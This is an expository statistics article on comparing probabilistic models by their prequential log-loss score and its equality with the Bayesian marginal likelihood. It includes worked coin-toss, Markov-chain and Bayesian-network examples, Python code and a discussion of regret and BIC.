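# Comparing probabilistic models by their summed one-step-ahead log-loss: the prequential score and the Bayesian marginal likelihood

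## What the score measures and where it came from

The prequential score measures how well a probabilistic model has forecast a sequence of data. The model forecasts the first item, then the second given the first, and so on to the end. Each forecast assigns probabilities to the possible next items, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that arrived. The score is the sum of these losses, so lower is better. Statisticians mostly use it to compare models by running them over the same sequence and seeing which has the smaller total. The British statistician Philip Dawid named the method in 1984. When the forecasts come from Bayesian updating, the score equals minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, a quantity Bayesian statisticians already had.

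### Models, priors and the marginal likelihood

Suppose someone records the weather, and the first four days are rain, rain, dry, rain. In a simple model of this record, each day has probability θ of rain, whatever happened on the other days. The model is a set of probability distributions with the same form, one for each value of θ, which is how Grünwald (2004) uses the word "model" in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A number that picks out one distribution from the set, such as θ, is a *parameter*, and it is free if the modeller does not fix its value before seeing the data.

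The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data under that value. For the four days above it is θ × θ × (1 − θ) × θ, which is 0.0625 if θ is 0.5 and 0.1024 if θ is 0.8. Judging a whole model by the likelihood of its best-fitting value works badly for flexible models. Grünwald's example is a family of models in which the chance of the next symbol depends on the symbols before it. If it can depend on enough earlier symbols, some member of the family gives the observed sequence probability 1, whatever that sequence is. Picking that member is overfitting, because it matches chance features of the observed data and will typically forecast new data poorly.

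The Bayesian remedy starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the parameter values before any data. To keep the arithmetic short, let θ be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with a prior probability of one third each.

The *posterior* is the prior updated on the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. After the four days, the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have posterior probabilities of about 4%, 36% and 60%.

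The *posterior predictive* is the forecast for the next item, averaged over the parameter values with each weighted by its posterior probability. Its probability of rain on the fifth day is 0.67, which is not one of the three permitted values of θ.

The *marginal likelihood*, also called the evidence, is the probability that the model gives to the whole data set after averaging over the prior. The three likelihoods are 0.0064, 0.0625 and 0.1024, and their average is 0.0571. When θ can take any value in a range, the average becomes an integral, which Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, write as

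$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where w is the prior. The weights in this average are the prior's and not the posterior's, which is easy to miss. Parameter values that turn out to fit terribly still count, in proportion to how plausible they looked at the start.

### Log-loss

The prequential score adds up the *log-loss* of each forecast, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A forecast that gave the outcome a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and one that gave it a quarter loses 2. If an event occurs, a forecast of 90% loses only 0.15 bits, a forecast of 1% loses 6.6, and a forecast of zero has an infinite loss, which no later forecast can offset. Most software uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

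A forecaster minimizes expected log-loss by stating honest probabilities. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 80% and announces 80% has a loss of 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 if it stays dry, for an expected loss of 0.72. Announcing 95% raises the expected loss to 0.92, because the loss on a dry day rises to 4.3 bits. Announcing 60% raises it to 0.85. If the loss were instead one minus the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the same forecaster would do best by announcing 100%, and the announcement would no longer show how likely the forecaster thinks rain is.

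The general result is the information inequality. If the data come from a distribution P, then any other distribution Q has a higher expected log-loss than P does:

$$E_P[-\log Q(X)] > E_P[-\log P(X)] .$$

Grünwald notes that if two forecasters both use wrong distributions, the one with the lower expected loss ends up ahead on a long sequence of independent draws from P, by a margin that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

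Squared error on the stated probabilities also has this property. Log-loss differs in that logarithms turn products into sums. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the ones before it, so the summed log-loss is minus the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the entire sequence.

For continuous data such as temperatures, the forecast is a probability density, so the log-loss depends on the units of measurement. It can also be negative, because a density can exceed 1. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit shifts every model's score by the same amount, so the differences between models stay the same.

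### Forecasting data the model has not seen

A sensible test of forecasting uses different data to fit a model and to test it. The simplest way is to fit the model to part of the data and compute its log-loss on the rest, which gives a *held-out score*. This wastes data, so people often rotate the held-out part. In *k-fold cross-validation*, they cut the data into k pieces, often five or ten, and score each piece with a model trained on all the others. In *leave-one-out cross-validation*, each piece is a single item.

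The prequential method keeps tuning and testing apart by using time, or at least order. The loop, close to the one that Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, presents in a set of lecture slides, goes like this:

1. Forecast the next item, using only the items so far.
2. Observe the item.
3. Add the log-loss of the forecast to a running total.
4. Update on the new item.
5. Repeat until the data run out.

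A *forecasting system* is any rule that turns the data so far into the next forecast. A model with free parameters needs a method for handling them before it becomes a forecasting system. One method is to use the posterior predictive. Another is to estimate the parameters from the data so far and forecast as if the estimates were true, which statisticians call a *plug-in forecast*.

Here is the loop on the rain record, with the three-valued prior and the posterior predictive as the forecast.

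| Day | Forecast probability of rain | Outcome | Log-loss (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | rain | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | rain | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | dry | 1.71 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 0.60 | rain | 0.73 | 4.13 |

The total is 4.13 bits, which equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood, 0.0571. This equality is exact for any prior and any data. A rival model with no free parameter, which gives rain a probability of one half every day, scores slightly better at 4.00, even though three of the four days were wet and the first model included 0.8 among its possible probabilities of rain. Forecasting 0.8 every day would have scored 3.29.

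Cross-validation and the prequential loop both avoid scoring a forecast on an item that helped to produce it. In ten-fold cross-validation, however, item 90 can help to forecast item 3 while item 3 helps to forecast item 90. In the prequential loop, each item can help to forecast only later items. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of Dawid's NeurIPS tutorial, calls the two-way influence "indirect substitution bias" and says that the one-way rule gives more reliable results, even for data with no natural order. Dawid is an advocate of the prequential approach, though, and cross-validation has the advantage that each of its forecasts uses nearly all the data, while the loop's first few forecasts use almost none.

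### Weather, doctors and data compression

Dawid (1984) introduced the word "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", to statistics in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he traces the idea partly to meetings where hospital doctors and statisticians discussed how best to use limited medical tests. The discussions turned to probability forecasts, and Dawid began to ask how anyone could check them. That led to his 1982 paper on calibration, the requirement that rain should fall on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. The paper used weather forecasting as its example, and Dawid then read what meteorologists had written on scoring forecasts and found it more sensible than much of what statisticians were doing.

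Dawid also had a philosophical motive. He took from the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti the view that statistics should be about things people can observe. We can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain the next day, but we never find out whether an inference about an unknown mean was right. Dawid went further than other Bayesians interested in prediction and held that statisticians should only be doing prediction. The 1984 paper attracted little interest. Shafer remembers recommending it to colleagues, who asked how it could be fundamental when most of statistics looks at observations in batches.

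Dawid says in the same interview that he used one-step-ahead forecasts because they were "the only thing I was able to work with". Forecasting a week ahead is an important problem, but the theory stops working so neatly, and the results start to depend on assumptions about the process behind the data.

In the same years the information theorist Jorma Rissanen reached the same sum from data compression. His minimum description length principle, from 1978, holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them. A code represents outcomes as strings of 0s and 1s. Grünwald gives an example in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 11. The lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, which are also the log-losses of a forecast that gives a, b and c probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. More generally, any probability distribution has a code whose length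 for each outcome is the log-loss in bits, rounded up to a whole number. Encoding a long sequence as a single block keeps the rounding to at most one bit in total.

The prequential score in bits is the length of a compressed file. Suppose a sender and a receiver run the same forecasting system. The receiver decodes the first item, updates the system, and then has the forecast needed to decode the second. The receiver cannot decode with items that have not arrived, so the rule against using later data holds automatically. Grünwald works through a sequence of 10,000 binary digits in which about one in five is a 1. A code built for that proportion needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits in total. The honest rain forecaster had the same average loss because that forecaster also faced four-to-one odds. The code must be fixed before the data are seen, because anyone who has already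 seen the sequence can devise a code that writes all of it as a single 1. Such a code is the compression equivalent of the model with the long memory.

Rissanen's first codes described the parameter values and then used them to describe the data. The length of the first part depended awkwardly on the precision chosen for the parameters. In 1984 Rissanen introduced the prequential code, which has no separate description of the parameters. Grünwald credits Rissanen and Dawid with independently discovering, that year, how the plug-in version of the total grows with the number of parameters. Urban Hjorth had published a related idea in 1982 under the name "forward validation".

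Rissanen and Dawid were also both suspicious of "true" models. Rissanen thought it a mistake to assume that some distribution generated the observed data and then reason from there, and Dawid told Vovk and Shafer, "I think there's just data." The score suits that outlook because it depends only on a forecasting system and a sequence, and it keeps its meaning as a record of past forecasts even if every model in the comparison is wrong.

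In practice, someone usually wants to know which of two models has better forecast a single sequence of perhaps a few hundred items, too short to spare any for a test set. On the rain record, the fixed forecast of one half does better, with a total of 4.00 bits against 4.13 for the model with a prior over θ. But if we remove 0.2 from the possible values of θ and split the prior evenly between the other two, the second model's total drops to 3.60 bits, which is better than the fixed forecast's.

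## Computing the score for counts with a Dirichlet prior

A few lines of algebra show why the log-losses on the rain record had to add up to the negative log marginal likelihood. For categorical data, a formula also gives this total from the counts, without running the loop.

### Why the sum equals the marginal likelihood

Write $m(x_1,\dots,x_i)$ for the marginal likelihood of the first i items. By definition it averages over the prior w, and we can split off the last item:

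$$m(x_1,\dots,x_i)=\int p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\;p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,w(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Now divide both sides by $m(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. On the right, the factor $p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,w(\theta)/m(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the posterior after i − 1 items, by Bayes' rule. So the right-hand side is the probability of the next item averaged over the posterior, which is the posterior predictive:

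$$p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=\frac{m(x_1,\dots,x_i)}{m(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})} .$$

Multiply these ratios together for i = 1 to n. Each numerator cancels the denominator of the next ratio, and the marginal likelihood of no data at all is 1, so only $m(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ survives. Taking minus logarithms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})=-\log m(x_1,\dots,x_n) .$$

For the rain record, the marginal likelihood is 0.5 after one day and 0.31 after two, and the ratio 0.31/0.5 = 0.62 is the forecast for day 2.

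The proof requires a prior that integrates to 1 and forecasts that come from Bayes' rule at every step. It does not assume that the model is true or that the items are independent. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, credits this reading of the marginal likelihood to Dawid's 1984 paper and concludes that the model with the highest marginal likelihood is also "the best sequential predictor" of the data under log-loss. Grünwald adds that, conversely, the forecasts of a plug-in system also multiply to a probability for the data set, though usually not one that comes from averaging the model over a prior.

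### The forecast and the closed form

Suppose each item falls into one of r categories, with unknown probabilities $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ that are the same for every item. A Dirichlet prior has one pseudo-count $\alpha_k>0$ per category, and its density is proportional to $\prod_k\theta_k^{\alpha_k-1}$. With two categories it is also called a beta prior. Let A be the sum of the pseudo-counts.

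Data in which category k occurs $N_k$ times have likelihood $\prod_k\theta_k^{N_k}$. Multiplying this by the prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha_k+N_k$ in place of $\alpha_k$. To get a forecast from it we need a standard integral over all sets of probabilities that sum to 1:

$$\int\prod_k\theta_k^{a_k-1}\,d\theta=\frac{\prod_k\Gamma(a_k)}{\Gamma\!\left(\sum_k a_k\right)} .$$

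Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. It satisfies Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x), and for a whole number n it equals (n − 1)!. The forecast for category k is the posterior mean of $\theta_k$. Computing that mean puts one more factor of $\theta_k$ in the integral, which raises $a_k$ by 1, and nearly everything cancels when we divide by the original integral. What remains is $a_k/\sum_j a_j$. With the posterior's values put in, and N for the total count,

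$$p(\text{next item is in category }k)=\frac{N_k+\alpha_k}{N+A} .$$

If every pseudo-count is 1, the prior is uniform and the forecast is $(N_k+1)/(N+r)$. This is Laplace's rule, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of each category to the data. In general, the forecast is a weighted average of the observed frequency $N_k/N$ and the prior mean $\alpha_k/A$, with weights proportional to $N$ and $A$, so the prior matters less as data come in.

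The closed form follows from multiplying the forecasts. The denominators are A, A + 1, and so on up to A + N − 1, whatever the items turn out to be. The numerator is $\alpha_k$ the first time category k occurs, $\alpha_k+1$ the second time, and so on up to $\alpha_k+N_k-1$. Products of this kind are ratios of gamma functions, so

$$m(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\frac{\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(A+N)}\prod_{k=1}^{r}\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_k+N_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)} .$$

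In *Learning Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013) derive the formula this way. In *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data*, Cooper and Herskovits (1992) instead integrate the likelihood against the prior. With uniform priors, their version uses only factorials: $(r-1)!\,\prod_k N_k!\,/\,(N+r-1)!$.

Papers differ in how they write the parameters of the Dirichlet prior. Cooper and Herskovits write N′ for the exponent in the prior, which is the pseudo-count minus 1, while Heckerman and colleagues write N′ for the pseudo-count itself. A value of 0 therefore means a uniform prior in the first convention and is not allowed in the second. Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler, in *Inferring Markov Chains*, also define their "fake counts" as one less than the pseudo-count. Anyone who copies a prior from a paper into code should check which convention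 it uses, because being off by one changes the score.

### Ten coin tosses

A coin comes up HHTHHTHHTH, with seven heads and three tails. The flexible model has a uniform prior on the coin's unknown bias, so it forecasts by Laplace's rule.

| Toss | Outcome | Heads, tails so far | Probability forecast for the outcome | Log-loss (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
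| 2 | H | 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | T | 2, 0 | 1/4 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | H | 2, 1 | 3/5 | 0.74 | 4.32 |
| 5 | H | 3, 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 | 4.91 |
| 6 | T | 4, 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 | 6.71 |
| 7 | H | 4, 2 | 5/8 | 0.68 | 7.39 |
| 8 | H | 5, 2 | 6/9 | 0.58 | 7.98 |
| 9 | T | 6, 2 | 3/10 | 1.74 | 9.71 |
| 10 | H | 6, 3 | 7/11 | 0.65 | 10.37 |

The ten forecasts multiply to 1/1320, and the closed form gives the same number, 7! × 3!/11!. The score is 10.37 bits.

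A rival model that says the coin is fair has a log-loss of 1 bit per toss, or 10 bits in total. The flexible model fits the data better in the sense that it includes a coin with a 70% chance of heads, which would have had a total log-loss of only 8.81 bits. But the flexible model had to estimate that 70% as the tosses came in. The two models agree on the first toss. After that, the flexible model's log-loss is 2.18 bits lower than the fair coin's on the six remaining heads and 2.54 bits higher on the three tails. Its largest single loss relative to the fair coin, 1 bit, comes on the third toss, which is tails when two heads have led the model to give tails a probability of only a quarter.

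The fair coin's total is lower by only 0.37 bits. Ten more tosses in the same proportions would give the flexible model the lower total, 19.63 bits against 20. Different pseudo-counts would also change the flexible model's total.

Forecasting with observed frequencies and no pseudo-counts gives an infinite log-loss on this sequence, because the third toss is tails and the observed frequency of tails after HH is zero. Grünwald uses the same opening, two of one symbol and then the other, to show why a plug-in forecast should not use raw frequencies for discrete data. Adding one imaginary observation of each outcome makes the loss finite and turns the plug-in forecast into Laplace's rule.

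### The order of the data

In the product of forecasts, each denominator depends only on the position in the sequence, and each numerator depends only on how many times that category has occurred before. Reordering the data therefore changes which numerator is paired with which denominator, but not the product. If the ten tosses had come as HHHHHHHTTT, the seven heads would have contributed 3 bits to the score and the three tails 7.37, for the same total of 10.37.

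There are 120 ways to arrange seven heads and three tails. Each has probability 1/1320, so the model assigns probability 1/11 to getting seven heads in ten tosses. It assigns the same probability to every other number of heads from 0 to 10.

Scoring only the counts, seven heads out of ten, instead of the sequence multiplies every model's probability by 120, the number of possible orderings. The flexible model's score drops to 3.46 bits and the fair coin's to 3.09, so the difference is still 0.37. Cooper and Herskovits make the same point about databases, where the number of possible orderings is also the same for every model and so cancels in the comparison. It does not cancel if someone scores one model on the sequence and the other on the counts, which is easy to do by accident because many statistical packages include the number of orderings in their binomial and multinomial functions.

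The score doesn't depend on the order of the items here because the model treats them as independent once the category probabilities are known. Not all prequential scores have this property.

### Markov chains

In a Markov chain of order k, the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the previous k symbols, called the *context*. The coin models above have order zero. A first-order chain over heads and tails has one probability of heads after a head and another after a tail.

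The usual prior gives each context its own independent Dirichlet distribution, so a forecast depends only on earlier items with the same context. We can therefore apply the closed form to each context's counts and add the scores. Strelioff and colleagues give the formula for a Markov chain of any order.

A short table is enough for the ten tosses. The first toss has no predecessor, so it has its own context. All pseudo-counts are 1.

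| Context | Heads next | Tails next | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| After H | 3 | 3 | 3! × 3!/7! = 1/140 | 7.13 |
| After T | 3 | 0 | 3! × 0!/4! = 1/4 | 2.00 |
| Total | | | 1/1120 | 10.13 |

The first-order chain scores 10.13 bits, against 10.37 for the zeroth-order model. It does better because heads followed every tail, even though it has two probabilities to estimate instead of one. Knowing that the previous toss was a head doesn't help, since heads and tails each came next three times. The fair coin still does better than both, at 10 bits.

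The sequence repeats HHT, a pattern that takes two symbols of memory to predict. Tails follows HH three times out of three, heads follows HT three times out of three, and heads follows TH two times out of two. A second-order chain gives these three sets of tosses probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3. The first two tosses lack a full context and have probability 1/2 each. The product is 1/192, or 7.58 bits, which is lower than even the 8.81 bits of the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight. Shuffling the tosses would remove this advantage. A Markov chain's score depends on the order of the symbols, but only through the transition counts and the opening symbols.

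The opening symbols are a common source of error. The formula in Strelioff and colleagues takes the first k symbols as given, so a higher-order chain is scored on fewer symbols. On the ten tosses, leaving out the first toss would lower the first-order chain's score to 9.13 bits, which looks better than the fair coin's 10 bits, but the fair coin scores 9 bits on the same nine tosses. This hardly matters in a sequence of thousands of symbols, but in a short one it can change which model scores better. Either every model should forecast every symbol, as in the table, or all of them should skip the same ones.

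Strelioff and colleagues tested the method on a source that never produces two 0s in a row. After a 1 the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is always 1, so the true order is one. They compared orders one to four at lengths from 100 to 1,000, with equal prior probabilities for the orders. The marginal likelihood selected order one at any reasonable length, with some risk of selecting too high an order at around 100 symbols or fewer. They used the source's expected counts instead of simulated sequences, so the result describes typical behaviour and gives little information about how often a single sequence would lead to the wrong order.

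Maximized likelihood would not work here, because of the overfitting described earlier. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) reports that the plain log-likelihood kept improving as the order of the Markov chain increased, even on random paths.

### Code, and how to check it

In double precision, the probability of any particular sequence of 1,100 fair tosses rounds to zero, and the gamma function overflows once its argument passes about 171, so code should work with logarithms throughout. Cooper and Herskovits recommend storing a table of log-factorials, which suits whole-number pseudo-counts. A log-gamma function, which most languages now supply, also handles fractional ones.

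The Python code below scores a chain of order k with both the running sum and the closed form, and stops if the two results don't match. The data are a list of category numbers starting from 0, and `alpha` is the list of pseudo-counts.

```
from math import lgamma, log
from collections import defaultdict

def closed_form(counts, alpha):
    # minus log marginal likelihood of one context, in nats
    s = lgamma(sum(alpha) + sum(counts)) - lgamma(sum(alpha))
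    for n, a in zip(counts, alpha):
        s += lgamma(a) - lgamma(a + n)
    return s

def score(data, k, alpha):
    table = defaultdict(lambda: [0] * len(alpha))
    running = 0.0
    for t, x in enumerate(data):
        context = tuple(data[max(0, t - k):t])
        row = table[context]
        running -= log((row[x] + alpha[x]) / (sum(row) + sum(alpha)))
        row[x] += 1          # update only after scoring
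    total = sum(closed_form(row, alpha) for row in table.values())
    assert abs(running - total) < 1e-9 * max(1.0, total)
    return total / log(2)    # bits

tosses = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0]    # H = 0, T = 1
for k in (0, 1, 2):
    print(k, round(score(tosses, k, [1, 1]), 2))
```

It prints 10.37, 10.13 and 7.58. The table holds only contexts that have occurred. A chain of order 10 over 26 letters has more than 10¹⁴ possible contexts, but one that never occurs contributes a factor of 1 to the probability and so adds nothing to the log-loss.

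The assertion catches the most tempting bug, which is updating the counts before computing the forecast, so that each item's forecast already includes that item. On the ten tosses with k = 0, this mistake would give 7.95 bits. That should look suspicious even without the closed form, because it is below the 8.81 bits of the best bias in hindsight. The marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it can't exceed the maximum likelihood. If a Bayesian model's score is lower than the log-loss of its own best parameter values, the code has a bug.

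### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network describes how several variables depend on one another, using a diagram with arrows between the variables and no loops. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its *parents*. The network gives the probability of each variable's value based only on its parents' values, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a complete row of data.

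If every variable is categorical, the parents' values play the part of the context in a Markov chain. Each variable gets one Dirichlet prior for each combination of its parents' values, and the marginal likelihood of the whole database is

$$\prod_i\prod_j\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_{ij})}{\Gamma(\alpha_{ij}+N_{ij})}\prod_k\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_{ijk}+N_{ijk})}{\Gamma(\alpha_{ijk})} ,$$

where $N_{ijk}$ is the number of rows in which variable i has its k-th value and its parents have their j-th combination of values. Dropping the index k means summing over it. Heckerman and colleagues call this the BD metric, for Bayesian with Dirichlet priors. With every pseudo-count equal to 1 it is the Cooper–Herskovits score, which software often labels K2 after the search algorithm in the same paper.

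Cooper and Herskovits illustrate it with ten cases, each recording whether a fault, x₁, and two findings, x₂ and x₃, are present or absent. They generated the cases from a network in which x₁ influences x₂ and x₂ influences x₃. The score of that network has five parts.

| Variable | Parent's value | Present, absent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | no parent | 5, 5 | 1/2772 |
| x₂ | x₁ present | 4, 1 | 1/30 |
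| x₂ | x₁ absent | 1, 4 | 1/30 |
| x₃ | x₂ present | 5, 0 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | x₂ absent | 1, 4 | 1/30 |

The product is 2.23 × 10⁻⁹, which gives a score of 28.74 bits. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to each of the 30 entries in the database scores 30 bits. In the rival network, x₁ influences both findings directly. Only the factor for x₃ changes, from 1/6 × 1/30 to 1/30 × 1/60, so the rival's marginal likelihood is exactly one tenth as large and its score is 32.06 bits.

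Each variable has its own terms in the score, so changing one variable's parents requires recomputing only that variable's terms. This makes it practical to search for good networks. Three variables allow 25 possible networks, but ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which is too many to score. The K2 algorithm takes the variables in an order that the user supplies. For each one, it starts with no parents and repeatedly adds the earlier variable that most improves the score, stopping when no addition improves it. Reusing terms relies on what Heckerman and colleagues call parameter modularity, the assumption that a variable has the same prior in any two networks where it has the same parents.

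Of the 25 networks, the reversed chain, from x₃ to x₂ to x₁, has the highest marginal likelihood for the ten cases, 2.29 × 10⁻⁹, which is 0.04 bits better than the chain that generated them. Both chains imply that x₁ and x₃ are independent given x₂, and they can represent the same probability distributions. Heckerman and colleagues argue that such networks should get equal scores unless the arrows are meant to represent causes. The scores differ here because of the pseudo-counts. With 1 everywhere, the variable at the start of the chain has two imaginary cases and the next variable has four, two for each value of its parent, so reversing the arrows changes the imaginary data. A suitable choice of prior makes the scores equal.

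The closed form needs complete data. If some entries are missing, the exact marginal likelihood is a sum over every way of filling them in, and ten missing yes-or-no entries give 1,024 completed databases. Cooper and Herskovits describe this sum but do not consider it practical for most real databases, and in the meantime they treat "unknown" as an extra category. This keeps the arithmetic easy, but the model must then also predict which entries will be missing.

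### Scoring only one of the variables

Often only one variable matters, such as a diagnosis, and the others help predict it. A natural score is then the sum of the log-losses for that variable alone. Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues (2013) note in *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* that this partial score, unlike the full one, depends on the order of the data.

The summed log-loss for the classes, each forecast after seeing that case's input, can depend on the order of the cases. Suppose a yes-or-no class influences a yes-or-no input, with pseudo-counts of 1. Two cases have class yes and input yes, and one has class no and input yes. If the class-no case comes last, the three classes get probabilities of 1/2, 8/11 and 2/11, for a total log-loss of 3.92 bits. If it comes first, the probabilities are 1/2, 3/11 and 1/2, and the total is 3.87 bits. The full score, for classes and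 inputs together, is 6.17 bits in both orders, so order changes how those bits divide between the classes and the inputs.

*Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification* (Heckerman and Meek, 2013) compares this with an alternative in which the model sees all the inputs first and then forecasts the classes one by one. By the chain rule, the total is minus the log of the probability of all the classes given all the inputs, so again the order of the cases doesn't matter. In the three-case example that probability is 1/15, which gives a score of 3.91 bits. With Dirichlet priors, though, the exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of cases. The two versions differed on every small network and data set that Heckerman and Meek tried. They agree if the model keeps the parameters for the inputs separate from those for the class given the inputs, as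 ordinary regression does. Otherwise, anyone who reports the case-by-case version should state the order of the cases or average the score over several orders.

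## Why complex models pay more here than on held-out data

Both the prequential score and held-out scores penalize a model for having parameters to estimate. The penalties differ in size, and only the prequential one keeps growing as the data come in.

### Best fit plus regret

A prequential score is the log-loss of the model's parameter values that fit the full data best, plus the *regret*, which is the extra loss from forecasting before those values were known. For the ten coin tosses HHTHHTHHTH, with every pseudo-count equal to 1, the two parts, in bits, are as follows.

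| Model | Best fit in hindsight | Regret | Prequential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Unknown bias | 8.81 | 1.55 | 10.37 |
| First-order chain | 6.00 | 4.13 | 10.13 |
| Second-order chain | 0 | 7.58 | 7.58 |

(The second row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) Each model in the list fits better than the one above it and has a larger regret. A more flexible model scores better overall if its fit improves by more than its regret grows. The second-order chain fits this sequence perfectly in hindsight, so its whole score is regret, but it still has the best score in the list.

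### Why regret grows with the logarithm of n

Take a coin with probability θ of heads, and a forecaster who estimates θ from the first i tosses. If the forecaster announces q instead of θ, the expected log-loss on the next toss rises above its minimum by about

$$\frac{(q-\theta)^2}{2\,\theta(1-\theta)}\ \text{nats}.$$

An estimate from i tosses has variance θ(1 − θ)/i, so the average of (q − θ)² is θ(1 − θ)/i. The factors of θ(1 − θ) cancel and leave an average excess loss of 1/(2i) nats, whatever the coin's bias. The same argument works for each parameter of a smooth model, so a model with k free parameters loses about k/(2i) nats on the forecast that follows i observations. Summing over the whole sequence gives

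$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{k}{2i}\approx\frac{k}{2}\ln n+\text{constant}.$$

This sum measures the forecaster's excess loss relative to the true parameter values, whereas regret measures it relative to the values that fit best in hindsight. The best-fitting values beat the true ones by k/2 nats on average because they also fit the noise. That amount doesn't grow with n, so it only changes the constant. The approximation is also poor for the first few forecasts, which depend heavily on the prior, but those errors only change the constant too.

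For a model with k free parameters, the regret (the extra loss from not knowing the parameters) is about (k/2) log₂ n bits after n items, so each doubling of the data adds about half a bit per parameter. The total keeps growing, but the average per item goes to zero.

For Bayesian forecasts, Grünwald and Roos give the constant as well:

$$\text{regret}\approx\frac{k}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi}+\frac12\ln|I(\hat\theta)|-\ln w(\hat\theta).$$

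Here $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting value, w is the prior density, and |I| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how steeply the expected log-loss rises as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$. A prior that is dense near $\hat\theta$ lowers the regret, but by an amount that stays fixed as n grows.

In 1978 Gideon Schwarz proposed ignoring the constant, which gives the Bayesian information criterion, or *BIC*, equal to the best-fit log-loss plus (k/2) ln n. Many papers and packages report twice this, −2 times the log-likelihood plus k ln n, so BIC differences from software usually need to be halved before comparing them with a difference in log marginal likelihood. BIC needs no prior and no integral, but its error doesn't shrink with more data. For a six-sided die with a uniform prior and balanced counts, the constant is −5.78 bits, so BIC overstates the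 evidence for a fair die by a factor of about 55 at any large n.

### Where (k/2) log n is the wrong charge

According to Grünwald and Roos, the expansion holds for coins, dice, normal distributions, ordinary regression and similar regular models, provided the best-fitting values stay away from the edge of their possible range. A coin that always lands heads violates this condition because its best-fitting probability of heads is 1. With a uniform prior, the score after n tosses is log₂(n + 1) bits and the best fit scores 0, so the regret is about twice what the formula gives. After 1,000 heads, it is 9.97 bits instead of 4.98.

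The formula also needs many observations per parameter. A 100-sided die has 99 free parameters. If 100 rolls show each face once, the exact regret under a uniform prior is 55 bits, but (k/2) log₂ n gives 329. Even after 10,000 rolls with 100 of each face, the exact regret is 341 bits and the formula gives 658. The error can be much larger for a high-order Markov chain, because k includes the parameters of contexts that never occur. With counts, the closed form is exact, so the approximation is unnecessary.

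The third kind of failure occurs in *singular* models, where different parameter values can make identical forecasts. The penalty can also be derived from the fact that the marginal likelihood is roughly the maximum likelihood times the share of the prior on parameter values that fit about as well as the best ones. In a regular model, data narrow each parameter to a range of width proportional to 1/√n, so each parameter multiplies the share by about 1/√n and adds (1/2) log n to the regret.

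Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each uniform between 0 and 1, and its forecasts depend only on their product. If the true product is zero, the data can show that ab is below about 1/√n, but a can be anything if b is small enough, and vice versa. The share of the prior with ab < 1/√n is (1 + ½ ln n)/√n. At n = 10,000 this share is 5.6%, which adds 4.2 bits to the summed log-loss. Two regular parameters, each narrowed to 1/100 of its range, would add 13.3 bits.

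Hidden Markov models have this problem. An unseen state moves from step to step as a Markov chain, and each state has its own distribution for the observations. If the data come from three states and the fitted model has four, the chain may hardly ever visit the extra state, in which case that state's observation distribution has little effect on the fit. The extra state may also be a copy of another, and then it hardly matters which of the two the chain is in. A superfluous parameter in a regular model improves the hindsight fit by a random amount that averages half a nat, but for hidden Markov models with too many states the improvement is unbounded, as Gassiat and Rousseau (2012) note in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*. They still prove that, with suitable priors, a Bayesian estimate of the number of states is consistent, so the problem lies in the formula, not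 in averaging over a prior.

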